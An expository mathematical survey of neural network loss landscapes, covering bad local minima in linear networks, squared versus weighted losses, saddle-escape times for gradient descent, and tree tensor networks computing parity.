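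The weights W₁ = 0 and W₂ = (1, 0) give the point (0, 0), where the loss is 0. To see that they are a local minimum, change each of the three numbers by at most 1/4. The new weights are W₁ = w and W₂ = (p, q), with |w| ≤ 1/4, p ≥ 3/4 and |q| ≤ 1/4, and they give x = pw and y = qw. It follows that

|y| = (|q|/p)|x| ≤ |x|/3.

Since y is also below 1, the loss is |x| + (1 − y) − 1 = |x| − y. This is at least 2|x|/3, so it is never negative. The original weights are therefore a local minimum with loss 0, which is worse than the optimum of −1.

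In function space, the origin is not a local minimum of f, because the loss falls as soon as y increases with x fixed at 0. Small changes to the weights cannot produce this move. They only reach points in a narrow double cone around the x-axis, where moving x away from 0 raises the loss by more than increasing y lowers it.

If the loss were differentiable, with derivatives f_x and f_y at the origin, the proof would run as follows. When W₂ = (1, 0), the derivative of L with respect to W₁ is f_x, so f_x = 0 at a local minimum. Changing W₂ to (1, δ) for a small nonzero δ leaves the product at zero, because W₁ = 0, so if the first point is a local minimum, the new one is too. The derivative there with respect to W₁ is f_x + δf_y, which must also be zero, so f_y = 0 and the whole gradient vanishes.

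At a kink, a convex function has a set of subgradients instead of a single gradient. These are the slopes of all the planes that touch the graph there without rising above it. For f at the origin, they are the vectors (s, −1) with s between −1 and 1. The weights W₁ = 0 and W₂ = (1, δ) satisfy the equation for a local minimum if some subgradient is perpendicular to (1, δ), and the subgradient (δ, −1) meets this condition. A different subgradient satisfies the equation for each δ. With a differentiable loss, the same gradient would have to be perpendicular to (1, δ) for every δ, so it would have to be zero.

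Smoothing the kink at x = 0 removes this bad local minimum but barely changes the loss. Replace |x| by x²/(2ε) when |x| ≤ ε and by |x| − ε/2 otherwise. This function is differentiable, and the weights W₁ = 0 and W₂ = (1, 0) become a saddle. For instance, W₁ = εδ and W₂ = (1, δ) give a loss of −εδ²/2. But if none of the three weights changes by more than 1/4, the loss cannot fall below −ε/18, although the optimum is still −1. For small ε, this saddle would be hard for a training algorithm to distinguish from the original local minimum. The theorem excludes only exact local minima and does not guarantee that nearby weights are noticeably better.

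Laurent and von Brecht use the same weights to show that convexity is also needed. With R(x, y) = x² − y², the bound |y| ≤ |x|/3 makes the loss at least 8x²/9 at all nearby weights, so W₁ = 0 and W₂ = (1, 0) are again a local minimum. R is differentiable and G = 0, as the general result requires, but the origin is a saddle of R, and R has no lowest value.

### The connection with openness

*Where is matrix multiplication locally open?* (Behrends, 2017) gives an exact test for the product of two matrices. Multiplication is open at (W₂, W₁) exactly when an arbitrarily small change to one of the matrices, with the product kept fixed, can either give W₁ a trivial kernel or make W₂ surjective. Openness here is relative to the set of all matrices with the product's shape, which is exactly the set of functions that a wide enough network can represent.

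Multiplication fails this test in the counterexample. W₁ must stay at 0 because W₂ is nonzero and the product has to remain zero. W₂ has a single column, so it can only produce outputs on one line in the plane. The same is true of every nearby pair of weights whose product is zero, so multiplication is not open at any of them.

The proof for differentiable losses therefore combines the gradient equations from several factorisations of the same matrix. It cannot rely on moving to nearby weights where multiplication is open, because there may be none. Trager and colleagues start by assuming that G is not zero. If the product also has less than the maximum possible rank, then arbitrarily close to any critical point there are weights with the same product that are not critical, so the critical point must be a saddle.

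Multiplication is open at some more distant factorisations of zero, such as W₁ = 1 and W₂ = (0, 0). The weights can reach this one from the bad local minimum of f if W₂ shrinks to zero while W₁ = 0, and W₁ then rises to 1. The product is zero throughout, so the loss stays at 0. Moving W₂ from (0, 0) to (0, 1) then lowers the loss steadily to −1, the global minimum. The loss never rises along this path, but until W₂ reaches zero, every point on the path is itself a local minimum.

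*Learning Deep Models* (Nouiehed and Razaviyayn, 2018) proves that multiplication is open at any weights whose product has the highest rank that the layer widths allow. In a wide enough network with d₀ ≤ dₕ, this holds because a product of rank d₀ requires Aₕ₋₁ to have a trivial kernel, so small changes to the last matrix alone produce every nearby A. Therefore, for any convex loss, differentiable or not, a wide enough linear network can have bad local minima only where A has less than full rank, as in the counterexample, where A is zero.

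### Reducing deep networks to two layers

Laurent and von Brecht observe that their general result needs the width assumption. A network with a bottleneck cannot represent full-rank matrices, so if the gradient of R vanishes only at full-rank matrices, G is nonzero at every critical point. Trager and colleagues point out that this does not imply bad local minima, because a local minimum where G is nonzero can still give the best function the network can represent.

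*Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (Zhang, 2020) shows that the number of layers doesn't affect whether a linear network has bad local minima. Let d be the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input and output layers. For a given convex differentiable R, the deep network has a bad local minimum exactly when the network with one hidden layer of width d has one. Since R includes both the loss and the training examples, this equivalence holds for each data set separately.

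One direction, that a bad local minimum of the smaller network gives one in the deep network, uses only the continuity of matrix multiplication. If the matrices P and Q are a bad local minimum of the smaller network, which computes PQ, the deep network can represent P with the matrices after its narrowest layer and Q with those before it. Small changes to the deep network's weights cause only small changes to P and Q, so they cannot lower the loss, and these weights are a local minimum. This minimum is also bad, because both networks can represent the same matrices, those of rank at most d, and so have the same lowest loss.

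For the other direction, Zhang starts from a local minimum of the deep network and splits the network at its narrowest layer, assuming that this layer is hidden. Let P be the product of the matrices after the split and Q the product of those before it. Each half is a linear network whose narrowest layer is at one end. With Q fixed, the loss is convex and differentiable in P, so Laurent and von Brecht's theorem implies that P minimises it. In the same way, Q minimises the loss with P fixed. The pair (P, Q) is therefore a critical point of the smaller network, but this does not yet show that it is a local minimum.

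The main step is to show that either G = 0, in which case A is a global minimum, or P and Q both have rank d. Suppose that P has a lower rank. It then sends some nonzero vectors in the narrowest layer to zero, and the matrices before the split can change in those directions without affecting A. As before, the new weights are also local minima, so for every new product Q′ the derivative with respect to P is zero:

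GQ′ᵀ = 0.

So G sends every row of Q′ to zero. But Zhang shows that if G is not zero, small changes to successive layers can give Q′ a row that G does not send to zero, which is a contradiction. Transposing everything gives the same result for Q.

If P and Q both have rank d, changing only the deep network's last matrix can produce any small change to P, and changing only its first can produce any small change to Q. So if the smaller network had a lower loss near (P, Q), the deep network would have a lower loss near the original weights. The original weights are a local minimum, so (P, Q) is one too. If the smaller network has no bad local minima, (P, Q) is a global minimum, and so are the original weights.

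Zhang extends the reduction to sums of several linear networks that have the same inputs and outputs and are trained together. The sum behaves like a single network with one hidden layer, whose width is found by adding up the width of each network's narrowest layer. If this total is at least as large as both the number of inputs and the number of outputs, there are no bad local minima for any convex differentiable loss. For example, suppose ten linear networks each have ten inputs, ten outputs and a layer with a single neuron. Each network can represent only matrices of rank one or zero, but their sum can represent every 10 × 10 matrix, and its training loss has no bad local minima.

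## What happens when a linear network has a bottleneck?

A bottleneck is a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output layer. A linear network whose narrowest layer has r neurons can represent exactly the matrices of rank at most r. With a bottleneck, this set is not convex. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank one, but their average, diag(1/2, 1/2), has rank two. The theorem of Laurent and von Brecht does not cover such networks, because its proof needs the set of representable matrices to be convex.

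Squared error still has no bad local minima in a linear network with a bottleneck, whatever the network's depth, widths or training examples. This is due to a special property of the ordinary distance between matrices. Other convex losses generally lack this property, and even a slightly reweighted squared error can have bad local minima.

### The theorems for squared error

In the 1980s, simulations had persuaded several researchers that local minima were not a serious obstacle to training neural networks, but no theorem supported this. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved one for linear networks with n inputs, n outputs and a single hidden layer of at most n neurons. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and Y the matrix whose columns are the targets. Baldi and Hornik assume that XXᵀ is invertible and that the matrix

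Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ

has n distinct positive eigenvalues. Under these assumptions, all local minima represent the same matrix, which is the global optimum, and every other critical point is a saddle. With p hidden neurons, the optimal network applies ordinary linear regression and then projects the result onto the p eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues. If the targets equal the inputs, the network is a linear autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The optimum is then principal component analysis, the standard linear method for compressing data.

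Baldi and Hornik added, without proof, that the main features of this landscape carry over to several hidden layers. Multiplying out the matrices on each side of a deep network's narrowest layer reduces it to a network with one hidden layer, but Kawaguchi (2016) shows in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that this argument is incomplete, because two parametrisations can represent the same functions and still have different local minima. For example, 2w² + w³ and w both take every real value, but only the first has a local minimum, at w = 0.

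Kawaguchi proved the deep case by a long analysis of second derivatives. The theorem allows any number of layers of any widths, but it assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that the network has at most as many outputs as inputs, and that the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct. Under these assumptions, every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle. All the saddles are strict when there is one hidden layer, but deeper networks also have non-strict ones.

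Kawaguchi also extends the theorem to deep ReLU networks, but under a much stronger assumption. Each path through the network must be active at random, with the same probability, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over this randomness turns the network into a linear one, and the result applies to the squared error of that averaged output. In an actual ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which neurons are active, so the assumption fails.

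Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, gave a shorter proof for linear networks that requires only that X and Y have full row rank (linearly independent rows). When all layers but one are fixed, the loss is an ordinary least-squares problem in the remaining matrix. Lu and Kawaguchi show that its solutions include a matrix of full rank. Moving the layer's weights slightly towards that matrix leaves the loss unchanged, and repeating this in other layers leads to a nearby local minimum whose product has rank r. At that minimum, small changes to the weights produce every nearby matrix of rank at most r, so the product is a local minimum among those matrices. Lu and Kawaguchi then show that the squared error has no bad local minima among matrices of rank at most r.

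Random targets satisfy the condition on Y if there are enough examples, but Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks* that targets generated by a linear network with a bottleneck do not. The outputs of such a network span at most r dimensions, and r is smaller than the output dimension, so Y cannot have full row rank. The earlier theorems therefore do not cover any data set that a network with a bottleneck can fit exactly.

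Zhu and colleagues prove that if X has full row rank, a linear network with one hidden layer of any width has no bad local minima and all its saddles are strict. Zhang later proved that linear networks of any depth have no bad local minima, with no conditions on the data, by combining the reduction to one hidden layer with an earlier result for one-hidden-layer networks.

### From squared error to distance

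It is easier to see why all these theorems hold by looking at matrices instead of weights. Trager and colleagues proved that every bad local minimum in the weights is a pure critical point and gives a bad local minimum among the matrices of rank at most r. It remains to show that the squared error has no bad local minima on this set.

Trager and colleagues first rewrite the squared error as a distance. Write ‖·‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and suppose that XXᵀ is invertible, with positive definite square root C. Expanding the squares gives

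‖AX − Y‖² = ‖AC − T‖² + constant, where T = YXᵀC⁻¹.

Multiplying A by the invertible matrix C does not change its rank, so training the network amounts to finding the matrix M = AC of rank at most r that is closest to the target matrix T. If XXᵀ is not invertible, the inputs span only a subspace of the input space, and the loss depends only on how the network acts on that subspace. Writing the inputs in coordinates on that subspace gives an equivalent problem with fewer input dimensions and an invertible XXᵀ.

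Any matrix T has a singular value decomposition,

T = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₘuₘvₘᵀ,

where the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, the vᵢ are too, and the singular values σᵢ are non-negative and in decreasing order. Here TTᵀ = Σ, so the eigenvalues in Baldi and Hornik's theorem are the squares of these singular values. The Eckart-Young theorem, a classical result on matrix approximation, states that keeping the r terms with the largest singular values gives a closest matrix of rank at most r.

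The theorem identifies the global minimum but does not rule out other local minima. Trager and colleagues extend it to all critical points. If the singular values are distinct and positive, the critical points among the matrices of rank r are exactly those obtained by keeping any r of the m terms. Only the matrix that keeps the r largest terms is a local minimum.

Adding a small matrix to M does not raise its rank if the small matrix's columns all lie in the column space of M, or if its rows all lie in the row space of M. If M is a critical point, the error T − M is perpendicular to every such change. The columns of T − M are therefore perpendicular to the columns of M, and its rows are perpendicular to the rows of M. As a result, the singular value decompositions of M and T − M combine into a singular value decomposition of T, and M consists of r of its terms.

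Now suppose that M keeps term j but drops term i, although σᵢ is larger than σⱼ. M can then exchange one for the other gradually, as Srebro and Jaakkola (2003) note in *Weighted Low-Rank Approximations*. One way is to replace σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ by s(θ)u(θ)v(θ)ᵀ, where

u(θ) = cos θ uⱼ + sin θ uᵢ,
v(θ) = cos θ vⱼ + sin θ vᵢ,
s(θ) = σⱼ cos²θ + σᵢ sin²θ.

As θ rises from 0 to 90 degrees, the rank stays at r and s(θ) rises from σⱼ to σᵢ. The squared distance to T changes by σⱼ² − s(θ)², so it keeps falling as θ rises, and M is not a local minimum.

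A matrix M of rank below r is not a local minimum either, unless it equals T, because adding a small multiple of a leading term of T − M brings M closer to T and keeps its rank at most r. Every local minimum therefore either equals T or keeps the r largest singular values, and in both cases it is global. The argument still holds when singular values are equal or zero, although there can then be infinitely many critical points.

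### A target with three critical points

Take a network with three inputs, one hidden neuron and three outputs, and suppose that XXᵀ is the identity and T = diag(3, 2, 1). The network can represent only matrices of rank one or zero. The critical points of rank one each keep one of the diagonal entries:

| Critical point | Squared distance to T | Independent descent directions |
|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 0, 0) | 2² + 1² = 5 | 0 |
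| diag(0, 2, 0) | 3² + 1² = 10 | 1 |
| diag(0, 0, 1) | 3² + 2² = 13 | 2 |

In general, there is one descent direction for each pair of a singular value that M keeps and a larger one that it drops. From diag(0, 2, 0), the path above turns towards the first axis, and the squared distance, 14 − (2 + sin²θ)², falls steadily from 10 to 5. From diag(0, 0, 1), the kept term can turn towards either of the first two axes. The zero matrix, at squared distance 14, is not a local minimum, since adding a small positive number to its first entry reduces the distance. The only local minimum is diag(3, 0, 0).

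In another early paper on linear networks, Baldi warned that saddles with a lower loss are harder to escape, because fewer directions lead down from them. Lower-loss saddles always have fewer descent directions when r = 1, as in the table, but for larger r this is only a tendency. With T = diag(10, 4, 3, 2, 1) and r = 2, keeping 10 and 1 gives a squared distance of 29 and three descent directions. Keeping 4 and 3 gives a larger squared distance, 105, but only two descent directions.

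### Bad local minima under a weighted squared error

The argument depends on the ordinary distance, in which every entry of the error matrix counts equally. Suppose instead that the target is diag(1, 0.9), the network has one hidden neuron, and the squared errors off the diagonal count double. For a matrix M with entries mᵢⱼ, the loss is

f(M) = (m₁₁ − 1)² + (m₂₂ − 0.9)² + 2m₁₂² + 2m₂₁².

This is the training loss of a network with two inputs and two outputs on two examples. The first has input (1, 0) and target (1, 0), and the second has input (0, 1) and target (0, 0.9). Errors count double on the output whose target is zero. The loss is smooth and strictly convex in M. Its global minimum among matrices of rank at most one is 0.81, which diag(1, 0) achieves. This is the minimum because f is never smaller than the unweighted squared distance from M to diag(1, 0.9), which is at least 0.81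 for these matrices by the Eckart-Young theorem.

The matrix diag(0, 0.9) has a loss of 1, and it is a local minimum. A nearby matrix of rank one has entries m₁₂ = a, m₂₁ = b and m₂₂ = c, with a and b close to 0 and c close to 0.9. Its determinant is zero, so m₁₁ = ab/c. Substituting this gives

f(M) − 1 = 2a² + 2b² − 2ab/c + a²b²/c² + (c − 0.9)².

Since 2ab ≤ a² + b², the first three terms add up to at least (2 − 1/c)(a² + b²), which is not negative when c ≥ 1/2. The last two terms are squares, so no rank-one matrix near diag(0, 0.9) has a loss below 1. The weights W₂ = (0, 0.9)ᵀ and W₁ = (0, 1) multiply to give diag(0, 0.9), so they are a bad local minimum of the training loss.

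With weight 1 off the diagonal, the same matrix is a saddle. Setting a = b = t and c = 0.9 changes the loss by

2t² − 2t²/0.9 + t⁴/0.81,

which is about −0.22t² for small t. Setting a = t and b = −t instead raises the loss.

For a target diag(σ₁, σ₂) with σ₁ > σ₂ > 0, the same calculation shows that diag(0, σ₂) is a local minimum whenever the off-diagonal weight exceeds σ₁/σ₂, which is 10/9 in the example. This threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1, so however small the reweighting, some target gives a bad local minimum. In this family, though, if the reweighting is small, the loss at the bad local minimum is only slightly above the best possible loss. The two losses are σ₁² and σ₂², so their ratio is less than the square of the weight.

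A weighting is harmless if the weight on output i of example j has the form sᵢtⱼ, with one positive factor for each output and one for each example, because rescaling the outputs and the examples then restores the ordinary squared error without changing any ranks. The weights in the example above do not have this form, because they single out particular outputs on particular examples. Srebro and Jaakkola explain that such weights arise when some entries are missing or when the measurement noise varies from entry to entry.

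General weights also make the global minimum hard to find. A singular value decomposition solves the unweighted problem efficiently, but *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (2010) proves that no efficient method can solve the weighted problem in general, unless P = NP. In Srebro and Jaakkola's experiments, however, a conjugate gradient method with a long-range search for the step size was very effective at avoiding bad local minima. A simpler method, which alternates between filling in missing values and computing an unweighted approximation, often ended in a bad local minimum when the noise was strong and very uneven.

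### How uneven must the loss be?

The target diag(1, 0.9) has rank two, so a network with one hidden neuron cannot match it. Li, Zhu and Tang (2016), in *The Non-convex Geometry of Low-rank Matrix Optimization*, show that bad local minima can also occur when a perfect fit exists. In their symmetric models, the second matrix is the transpose of the first, so two numbers x and y represent the matrix with rows (x², xy) and (xy, y²). The target is the 2×2 matrix of ones, which x = y = 1 matches exactly, and the loss is half the weighted sum of squared errors. Bad local minima exist if the diagonal errors have more than three times the weight of the others, and none exist if the ratio is below three. With weights of five on the diagonal and one elsewhere, x = √(2/3) and y = −√(2/3) is a local minimum with a loss of 10/3.

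Li and colleagues also give a condition that rules out bad local minima in these symmetric models. If the loss's largest curvature along low-rank directions is at most 1.5 times its smallest, and the best positive semidefinite matrix, with no limit on rank, has rank at most r, then every critical point that is not a global minimum is a strict saddle. The rank condition matters because in the two-output example, where the unrestricted optimum had a higher rank than the network could represent, a weight ratio just above 10/9 was enough to create a bad local minimum.

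Trager and colleagues tested more general changes to the squared error on 3×3 matrices of rank one. They replaced ‖M − T‖² with ‖φ(M − T)‖², where φ is a linear map that mixes the nine entries of the error. The new loss is still quadratic and convex in M. Its critical points on the set of rank-one matrices solve a system of polynomial equations, and algebraic geometry gives the total number of solutions, real and complex. For the ordinary squared error and almost every target, there are three solutions, all real, as with diag(3, 2, 1). For almost every φ, there are 39. A network can represent only the real solutions, and their number varies with T.

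Trager and colleagues drew 2,000 random pairs of φ and T, with integer entries between −10 and 10, and numerically found between 3 and 13 real critical points for each pair. There was one local minimum in 597 cases, two in 1,005, three in 365 and four in 33, so 1,403 pairs (about 70%) had more than one. Random choices almost never give two local minima exactly the same loss, so nearly all of these pairs have a bad one. A random φ usually distorts the squared error heavily, so the 70% is not an estimate of how common bad local minima are under mild reweighting.

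Trager and colleagues compare the ordinary squared error to the distance from a point to a circle. For any point other than the centre, this distance has one minimum, one maximum and no other critical points on the circle. Stretching the circle into an ellipse gives a point near the centre two local minima, one on each of the flatter sides, and usually only one of them is global. Changing φ stretches the set of low-rank matrices in a similar way.

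## Does the absence of bad local minima make gradient descent fast?

Linear networks trained with squared error have no bad local minima, but gradient descent could still converge to a saddle or take too long to make useful progress. When all saddles are strict, almost no starting point leads to one, but this does not limit how long gradient descent takes. In deep linear networks, and in a more expressive family called tree tensor networks, the time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

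### Why gradient descent avoids strict saddles

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) prove in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. They assume that the loss has continuous second derivatives, that its gradient is Lipschitz with constant β, and that the step size is below 1/β. The starting point must come from a distribution with a density, so that sets of zero volume have zero probability.

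The reason is easiest to see for the quadratic loss ½ Σ λᵢxᵢ², which has a saddle at the origin if some λᵢ are positive and the others negative. A step of size η multiplies xᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. This factor lies between 0 and 1 if λᵢ is positive and exceeds 1 if λᵢ is negative. Gradient descent therefore converges to the saddle only if the starting point has no component in the directions of negative curvature. Such points form a subspace of lower dimension, which has zero volume.

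Near a general strict saddle the loss is only approximately quadratic, but the stable manifold theorem, a classical result on dynamical systems, leads to the same conclusion. The nearby points from which gradient descent stays close and converges to the saddle lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, which has zero volume. From a distant start, gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it lands on this surface after some number of steps. With a step size below 1/β, each step is an invertible map with a smooth inverse, so the starts that land on the surface after k steps also have zero volume. Combining these starts over all k still gives a set of zero volume, because there are only countably many values of k.

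This argument applies only when there are at most countably many saddles. Linear networks have continuous families of them, because multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the theorem to such families and to some losses whose gradient is not Lipschitz everywhere. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) applies a strict-saddle theorem to linear networks.

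Avoiding saddles does not guarantee convergence, since the weights could grow without limit. Lee and colleagues show that bounded weights converge if the loss satisfies the Łojasiewicz gradient inequality. Every analytic function satisfies this inequality, which is weaker than the PL inequality. If all saddles are strict and all local minima are global, the limit is then a global minimum for almost every starting point. Linear networks with one hidden layer have such a landscape under the conditions of Zhu and colleagues' theorem. Lee and colleagues also give rates of convergence, but these include an unspecified constant that can be large enough to cover any amount of time spent near saddles.

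### How strict saddles can cost exponential time

Suppose the loss near a saddle is x₁² − x₂² and the step size is 1/4. Each step of gradient descent halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 3/2. If x₂ starts at 10⁻⁶, it takes 35 steps to exceed 1. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/|x₂| at the start, so a saddle like this one causes a long delay only if the starting point is extremely close to the line x₂ = 0.

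A sequence of saddles can bring gradient descent that close even from an ordinary starting point. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes d strict saddles in turn. As it leaves one saddle, the coordinate along which it must leave the next keeps shrinking. With the factors 1/2 and 3/2 from above, it takes about 1.7 steps of growth to undo each halving, so each saddle takes at least 1.7 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 steps, the twentieth takes more than 250,000.

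Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent, started uniformly at random in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. A similar result holds for Gaussian starts. The function's size and the Lipschitz constants of its gradient and Hessian grow only polynomially with d, so it is not pathological in the usual sense. Its 2ᵈ local minima are mirror images of one another, so they are all equally good. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) reports exponential escape times for a function of only two variables.

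Adding a little random noise removes this delay. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analyse a version of gradient descent that adds a random vector from a small ball whenever the gradient is small and no noise has been added recently. The noise gives the weights a new component in the downhill direction at each saddle, so the delays no longer build up. On Du and colleagues' function, this method reaches a local minimum in polynomial time.

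The general guarantee is that the method finds a point where the gradient is at most ε and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√(ρε), where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. If B bounds the size of the loss, the number of steps is at most proportional to

(βB/ε²) log⁴(dβB/(ε²δ)),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The dimension d enters only through a logarithm, as long as β, B and ρ do not grow with it. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a similar result for noisy gradients, with about 1/ε⁴ steps instead of 1/ε².

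A non-strict saddle meets this guarantee because its gradient is zero and its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The method may therefore return such a saddle, and linear networks with three or more layers have one.

### The flat saddle at zero weights

Like the loss (abc − 1)²/2 at the origin, every linear network with three or more layers has a critical point where all the weights are zero, as Laurent and von Brecht point out. To see how the loss behaves nearby, choose any weight matrices and multiply each of them by a small number t. Their product is then multiplied by tʰ, where h is the number of layers, and the loss becomes

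L(tW₁, …, tWₕ) = R(0) + tʰ⟨G, Wₕ⋯W₁⟩ + smaller terms.

Here G is the gradient of R at the zero matrix, and the angle brackets mean the sum of the products of corresponding entries. If G is not zero, some choice of matrices makes the second term negative, and reversing the sign of one matrix makes it positive, so the zero weights are a saddle. The saddle is strict with two layers, because the loss can fall like t², but non-strict with three or more, because the loss then has no quadratic term. The gradient shrinks like tʰ⁻¹, so each extra layer makes the loss flatter near zero.

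A chain of single neurons shows how much time this costs. Take one weight per layer, a single example with input 1 and target 1, and the loss (w₁w₂⋯wₕ − 1)²/2. If all the weights start at the same value w, they stay equal under gradient flow, and

dw/dt = (1 − wʰ)wʰ⁻¹.

While w is small, the first factor is close to 1, so dw/dt ≈ wʰ⁻¹. For h = 2 the solution grows exponentially, and the time to get from w₀ to 1 is log(1/w₀). For h ≥ 3 it is

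(w₀^−(h−2) − 1)/(h − 2).

| Layers | Time from w₀ = 0.1 | Time from w₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 |
| 6 | about 2,500 | about 25 million |

The exact flow never reaches 1, but starting from 0.1, the omitted factor adds less than one unit of time before the weights reach 0.9. With six layers, the weights take about 2,340 of the 2,500 units just to grow from 0.1 to 0.2. A larger constant step size cannot make up for this slow start, because the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian near the minimum is h, and gradient descent is unstable there if the step size exceeds 2/h. Six layers therefore need at least about 7,500 steps.

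The table also shows why noise helps less at a flat saddle. Starting ten times closer to zero adds 2.3 units of time with two layers, but multiplies the time by 10,000 with six. A small random displacement gets gradient descent away from a strict saddle quickly, but it can leave a deep network almost as slow to escape a flat one as before.

### Random starts in deep chains

Gradient descent can be just as slow from a common random start as from the artificial start with every weight at 0.1. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studies chains with Xavier initialisation, a standard method that gives each weight mean zero and a variance of one divided by the layer width. The width of a chain is one, so the variance is also one. A Gaussian weight with this variance has an average absolute value below 0.8. With 50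 layers, the average absolute value of the product is then below 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is also exponentially small.

Shamir shows that the small gradient at the start does not grow quickly. It stays exponentially small throughout a region around the starting point, and gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to leave this region. Every point in the region has a loss well above the lowest loss. Therefore, with probability exponentially close to one, the number of steps needed to get within a fixed distance of the lowest loss grows exponentially with depth. This holds even if the step size grows exponentially, up to a certain rate. The theorem covers squared error and logistic loss with a target of −1, and a similar proof works for a target of 1. Both losses are convex and differentiable, so these chains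 have no bad local minima.

Starting all the weights near 1 avoids a tiny initial product, but Shamir shows that training is still slow if the target is −1, because the product has to change sign. All the weights shrink together, and by the time they reach 3/4, the product of 50 of them is below one millionth. Progress nearly stops until one weight crosses zero, after which the others grow again and training converges. For squared error, Shamir also proves that gradient descent converges in time at most roughly exponential in depth, under mild conditions on the initial weights.

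Wider networks are less prone to this problem. Shamir's explanation is that a single number cannot change sign without passing through zero, whereas a matrix can go around any particular point. Shamir trained products of two to eight 25×25 matrices towards minus the identity matrix, with 50 runs for each setting and up to a billion steps per run. The time appeared to grow exponentially with depth under Xavier initialisation and when the matrices started very close to the identity, but not when they started near the identity with more randomness. Exponential times were not particularly common in further experiments with other losses, but polynomial-time guarantees for linear networks still need assumptions that exclude the bad cases.

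### Tree tensor networks

In these chains the target is trivial, and a better starting point would solve the problem. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, which can represent targets that are themselves hard to learn. A tree tensor network is a tree in which every node holds a trainable multilinear map. Such a map takes several vectors and is linear in each when the others are fixed, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. Each node applies its map to the vectors from its children and passes the result to its parent. The bond dimension of an edge is the length of the vector passed along it. If the tree is a single path, the model is a linear network.

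Branching allows the model to compute logical functions. If the vector (1, 0) represents the bit 0 and (0, 1) represents the bit 1, then for any two-input logic gate, some bilinear map sends the vectors for the input bits to the vector for the output. A tree of such maps with bond dimension 2 can therefore compute any logical formula that uses each input once. For example, a tree of n − 1 exclusive-or gates computes the parity of n bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

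Parity is a standard example of a function that is easy to compute but hard to learn. In 1998, Michael Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can learn the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits from statistical queries, which reveal only approximate averages over the data. Roughly, this is because two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so averages give almost no information about which subset is correct. The gradient of the average loss is also an average, so the result applies to gradient descent under the usual model of limited precision. Furman and colleagues conclude that polynomial-size tree tensor networks can represent some targets that gradient descent cannot learn in a polynomial number of steps.

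Furman and colleagues prove that every local minimum with minimum norm is a global minimum with zero loss, which rules out bad local minima of that kind as the explanation. Weights have minimum norm if no other weights that represent the same function have a smaller sum of squares. The theorem is for squared error averaged over all possible inputs, and it holds for every realisable target (one that some choice of weights represents exactly), including the parities.

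The proof relies on unused directions, much like Laurent and von Brecht's proof for linear networks. At a minimum-norm critical point that is not a global minimum, some edges use fewer dimensions than they have. A connected group of these edges joins some number N of nodes, and each edge has a direction that neither of its end nodes uses. We can change all N maps by an amount proportional to t, so that the changes pass signals to each other only through these unused directions. If we changed only some of the nodes, the output would stay the same, because an unchanged neighbour would not use the new signal. Changing all N together changes the output by an amount proportional to tᴺ. With the right choice of changes, this reduces the loss, so the point is a saddle. The saddle may be very flat, because the loss along this path falls only like tᴺ.

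The minimum-norm condition is fairly natural, because gradient flow that starts at minimum-norm weights preserves it, and a penalty on the squared weights drives any departure from it to zero exponentially fast. But the theorem fails without the condition. Furman and colleagues give a network with one central node and three leaves that has a bad local minimum with a loss of 1/2, where the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Adding the missing part of the target requires changing all three leaves, so small changes reduce the loss by an amount at most proportional to the cube of their size. The central node has superfluous weights that turn the same changes into errors elsewhere, which increase the loss in proportion to the square of the size of the changes. For small changes, this increase is larger than the reduction. Bad local minima can also occur if the target is not realisable, if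 the loss is not squared error, or if the network contains loops.

Without the minimum-norm condition, a path still leads from any non-optimal weights to weights with lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. The path can begin with a long flat stretch, so its existence does not rule out bad local minima.

Furman and colleagues checked the theorem on minimum-norm local minima in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They also checked a companion theorem, which states that any critical point other than a global minimum leaves some of the network's capacity unused. AI models wrote the formal proofs, and the human authors confirmed that the formal statements match the intended ones. The work exposed a gap in the original argument for the case where the target is zero, and the authors repaired it. The Lean proofs do not cover the result on non-rising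 paths or the analysis of parity that follows.

### The parity saddle

If bad local minima are not the obstacle, flat saddles may be. Furman and colleagues examine one for the parity of all n bits, where n is a power of two and at least four. The network receives the bits x₁, …, xₙ and a candidate answer y, and should output 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. The target is therefore

½ + ½(−1)^(x₁ + … + xₙ + y).

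When every entry of every map is 1/2, the network outputs 1/2 for every input. It has learned the constant part of the target but not the alternating part.

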